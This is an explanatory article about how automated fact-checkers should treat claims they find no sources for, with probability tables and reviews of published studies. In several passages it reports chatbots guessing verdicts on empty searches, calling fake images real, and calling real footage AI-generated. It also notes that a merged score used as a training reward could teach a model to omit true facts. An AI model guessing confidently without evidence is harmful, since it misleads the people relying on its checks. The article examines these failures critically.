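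Many pages don't say where their information came from, and some original sources are offline or behind a paywall. If the checker can't trace two agreeing pages to their sources and has no sign that their authors worked separately, it should count them as little more than one source.

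## What follows when no source is found?

A checker often finds no page that settles a claim. Suppose a chatbot writes that the library in a small town opened in 1923, and a search returns only the library's opening hours and some photographs. The claim is unsupported, but it may still be true. The failed search is a strong reason to doubt the claim only if the search would probably have found the year had 1923 been correct.

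### Unsupported is not false

Scores such as FActScore and VeriScore count contradicted and unsettled claims together. Suppose two generators write 100 claims each, and the checker finds support for 70 from each. For the first generator, sources contradict 2 of the remaining 30 claims and leave 28 unsettled. For the second, they contradict 25 and leave 5 unsettled. Both generators score 70%, although the second has probably made far more errors.

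A merged score also favors models that stick to well-documented subjects. If developers use it as a training reward, the model may learn to leave out true facts that few websites mention.

The unsettled group can be very large. For LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. The model began with the engineer Vannevar Bush and went on to the people and things that each article linked to. They then randomly sampled 1,000 articles. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each and compared them with Wikipedia's article on the same subject.

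Wikipedia had an article on only 567 of the 1,000 subjects. For those, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The AI-generated text scores 68.4% if the unsettled claims are included in the total and 97.1% if they are left out.

For the 433 subjects missing from Wikipedia, the checker used Saeed and Razniewski's list of 133 approved websites. It found usable pages for 311 of the subjects. These pages supported 57.6% of the claims, contradicted 0.6% and left 41.8% unsettled. The checker found no usable pages for the other 122 subjects.

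Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model's problem is a lack of coverage rather than a tendency to make things up. Their main evidence is that the unsettled share rose from 4% in articles one link away from Bush to 43% in articles six links away, while the contradicted share never exceeded 2%.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a checker needs a relevant page to contradict a claim as well as to support one. If a model gives a false birthday for a minor official, there is probably no page with the right one. Six links from Bush, 1% of claims were contradicted and 43% were unsettled, so the true share of false claims could be anywhere from 1% to 44%, even if every verdict was correct. Models are less accurate on rare facts than on common ones, so 1% is probably too low.

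Whether a claim is unsettled also depends on the sources. In another test, GPT-5-mini wrote articles on the subjects of the 1,000 most-edited pages in English Wikipedia. Checking the claims against Wikipedia left 13.3% unsettled, compared with 23.0% for the 133 websites. The contradicted share was almost the same (0.8% and 0.7%).

### How much a failed search should change your mind

Coverage is the chance that the sources searched contain findable evidence for a claim that is true. Let c be the coverage, p the probability that the claim is true before the search, and f the chance that a false claim finds apparent support. If the search finds no support, the probability that the claim is true becomes

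p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose 90% of a generator's claims are true, and the search finds apparent support for 5% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are false, and the search finds no support for 95 of them. The number of true claims without support depends on the sources' coverage.

| Coverage | True claims without support | False claims without support | Chance that a claim without support is true |
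|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 | 95 | 9% |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 80% | 180 | 95 | 65% |
| 40% | 540 | 95 | 85% |
| 5% | 855 | 95 | 90% |

With 95% coverage, a failed search lowers the probability that a claim is true from 90% to about 32%, so the claim is probably false. With 40% coverage, the probability falls only to about 85%. Out of 1,000 claims, a system that deleted every unsupported one would remove 540 true claims and 95 false ones. At 5% coverage, a failed search provides no information, because the search fails to find a source equally often for true and false claims.

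Finding no source is informative only when the places searched are known to cover most of the relevant material. For example, library catalogs and publishers' sites list nearly all recent articles in major journals, so if a search for the exact title of such an article finds nothing, the reference is probably wrong or invented.

High coverage may not be enough if the generator is very accurate. If 99% of claims are true and the search has 95% coverage, a claim the search fails to support still has an 84% chance of being true.

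Readers can also easily blame a failed search for doubt that was justified before it. Suppose only 70% of a model's claims about obscure people are true, and coverage is 40%. After a failed search, the probability that a claim is true falls to 60%. A reader is right to be wary of such a claim, but mostly because the model is unreliable on the subject. Of the 40 percentage points of doubt, 30 were there before the search and only 10 came from its failure.

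Developers can estimate coverage by running their checker on claims they already know to be true and counting how many it marks as supported. They can estimate f by running it on altered versions of the same claims. The test claims need to be as obscure and recent as those the checker will be used on, since famous facts would make coverage look too high.

The sample also needs to be fairly large. If the checker finds support for 95 of 100 true claims, its real coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. In the example above, the probability that a claim is true after a failed search would be 51% at 89% coverage and 16% at 98%.

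### Where coverage is low

Sources are most clearly lacking for obscure subjects. LLMpedia found that Wikipedia had articles on 92% of the subjects two links from Bush but only 51% of those six links away.

Local news has a similar problem. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had language models write news stories containing deliberate errors, then judge the claims in them. Without search, GPT-4o failed on 80% of the claims in its own local stories and 39% of those in its national and international ones. These failures include claims it declined to judge and a few correct verdicts with bad reasoning. The test measured what the model remembered rather than what a search could find, but both depend on how much people have published about an event.

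Coverage also tends to be lower for subjects outside the English-speaking world. When the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote LLMpedia articles about the US civil rights movement, Wikipedia had pages on 83.0% of the subjects, and 17.4% of the claims could not be settled from it. For articles about Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, the figures were 70.3% and 24.8%. These figures compare topics rather than languages, but a checker that searches only in English would probably do worse on a claim whose evidence exists only in Indonesian.

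Some evidence exists, but the checker can't access it. In an early study, the Reuters Institute found that ChatGPT's news answers depended heavily on which news sites had blocked it. Of its news-like answers, 72% linked to an outlet's homepage and only 10% to a specific story. A homepage is little use as evidence because its contents change and the reader still has to find the article. Other records, such as medical files and a company's internal sales figures, were never on the public web.

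New research can also be hard to find for a while. A result that a laboratory announced yesterday may appear only in one PDF that search engines haven't indexed yet.

Archives of earlier fact-checks cover only a small part of what people say. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared 22,349 articles from two American fact-checking organizations, PolitiFact and Snopes, and found only 749 matching claims. After adjustments, the verdicts conflicted on just one of these, so a match in such an archive is valuable. Because so few claims are covered, the lack of a match is almost no evidence of whether a claim is true.

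A checker can also miss evidence that is public. In the test of PolitiFact ratings that the Stanford Cyber Policy Center describes, built-in web search was not enough, but curated evidence raised macro-F1 from 0.27 to 0.90. Coverage therefore has to include the quality of the search, because a weak search engine can make a well-documented claim look unsupported.

### Claims less than a day old

Coverage of a new story can change within hours. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested a checker called RealTiCheck under these conditions. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time. RealTiCheck searched the web for news about each claim and used language models to judge what it found. It marked a claim as supported if a large enough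 share of the evidence supported it.

When the required share was 25%, RealTiCheck's F1 score for supported claims was 0.83, measured against the fact-checkers' verdicts. When the required share was 75%, its precision was 0.88, so the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of its "supported" verdicts. Its F1 score was 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers all agreed, which suggests that some of its apparent errors were on claims that people also found hard to judge.

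This is good agreement for such recent news, but RealTiCheck only classifies claims as supported or unsupported by the evidence. An unsupported claim could be a rumor that reporters have refuted or a true event that no outlet has reported yet, and the F1 scores for supported claims don't separate the two. The fact-checkers were also working with early evidence, so a verdict that matches theirs could still be wrong.

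Arya and colleagues were surprised that a simple majority vote among the sources often did worse than a threshold, possibly because many articles about an event don't mention the detail being checked, and a majority vote counts them as opposing the claim. In their tests on older datasets, using only relevant documents improved macro-F1 by 14.7%, which fits this explanation.

Full Fact (2026) looked at what happens when the missing evidence appears. Its staff asked chatbots about fake images, miscaptioned videos and other false claims before and after the charity published its own articles about them. The analysis, published in August, lists 33 mistakes from before the articles appeared and six from after. Some entries involve several chatbots.

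| False claim | Wrong before the article | Wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated image of Earth came from the Artemis II mission | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| A video of a September 2025 march showed one in May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| A fake picture showed a human chain around an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |

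In these three cases, the number of wrong answers fell from 11 to four. Full Fact's articles probably helped, but there was no comparison group of uncorrected fakes. Other outlets may have exposed the same fakes in the meantime, and chatbots' answers vary from day to day. The remaining mistakes show that publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find it or use it.

Before the corrections appeared, several chatbots called fake pictures real. A chatbot that found no reliable account of a picture could have said that it couldn't confirm where the picture came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake with genuine but falsely captioned footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates. It called the footage AI-generated both before and after Full Fact published its article.

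The chatbots in NPR's test did much better, perhaps because the false stories were already known and there was more to find.

### Guessing when the search returns nothing

A checker that finds no source should report that, but models sometimes give a verdict anyway. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4o Google results for 697 claims from news stories it had written. The search returned nothing for 114 of them. GPT-4o declined to judge 40 of these and gave a verdict on the other 74.

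It was right about 64 of the 74, or 86%, but that doesn't justify guessing in general. The stories contained deliberate errors, and 532 of the 697 claims (76%) were false, so a model that treats an empty result as a sign that a claim is false will usually be right on such material. If only 5% of claims were false and coverage was low, most of the claims it rejected would be true. Yao and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have encouraged these guesses by introducing the search results and then giving an empty list.

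Across all the claims, search reduced the share that GPT-4o declined to judge from 45% to 16%, but raised wrong verdicts from 4.7% to 13%. The increase in errors was greatest for true claims. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 4 of the 165 true claims without search and 24 with it. Yao and colleagues attribute 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to bad reasoning and 10 to the lack of any results. Irrelevant results therefore caused more errors than empty searches did, though they were also much more common.

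Some newer models guess less often when they lack evidence. When Deng and colleagues removed the evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite almost always dropped its original verdict eventually. Full Fact's results suggest that some chatbots still answer too confidently about recent events, though either misleading pages or empty searches could have caused the mistakes.

Developers can prevent the simplest kind of guess without a better model. If the search returns nothing, the program can record "not found" without running the model. In the 2025 test, this would have removed all 74 guesses, including the 64 that happened to be right. Losing those 64 is reasonable when the verdict is supposed to rest on evidence.

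Irrelevant results are harder to handle. The program could require the model to quote a passage that conflicts with the claim before accepting a verdict of "contradicted". This rule needs testing because it could also overturn correct verdicts.

### What readers should see

Readers need to know whether the checker found evidence against a claim, found nothing that settled it, or had no way to check it. Each result calls for different information.

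| Result | When it applies | What to show with it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | A passage conflicts with the claim | The passage, its source and its date |
| Not found | The search found nothing that settles the claim | Where and when the checker searched, and its coverage for claims of this kind |
| Not checkable | The claim is an opinion or a prediction, or only private records could settle it | The reason, and who might have the records |

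For the library, the checker might report that it searched the town's website and two newspaper archives on 5 December and found no opening date. A local reader would know to ask the librarian. If the chatbot had also called the library the prettiest building in town, that claim would be "not checkable", and the checker would not need to search.

The program should base "not found" on its search record, not just on the model's verdict, because a model may return "not enough information" even when it has the complete evidence. If the search found a relevant passage but the model returned that verdict, the program should show the reader the passage.

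Clear labels may still mislead people. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports a randomized experiment which found that a language model's fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Some readers may take "not found" to mean "false", and others may take the absence of a "contradicted" label as approval. Developers should test the wording by asking readers how likely each claim is to be true. For a "not found" claim with a 90% chance of being true before the search and 40% coverage, their answers should average about 85%.

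A checker who finds no source for a claim about a recent event should also search again later. Suppose coverage rises from 40% on the first day to 95% a week later. A claim that was 85% likely to be true after the first search found nothing is only 32% likely to be true if the second search also finds nothing.
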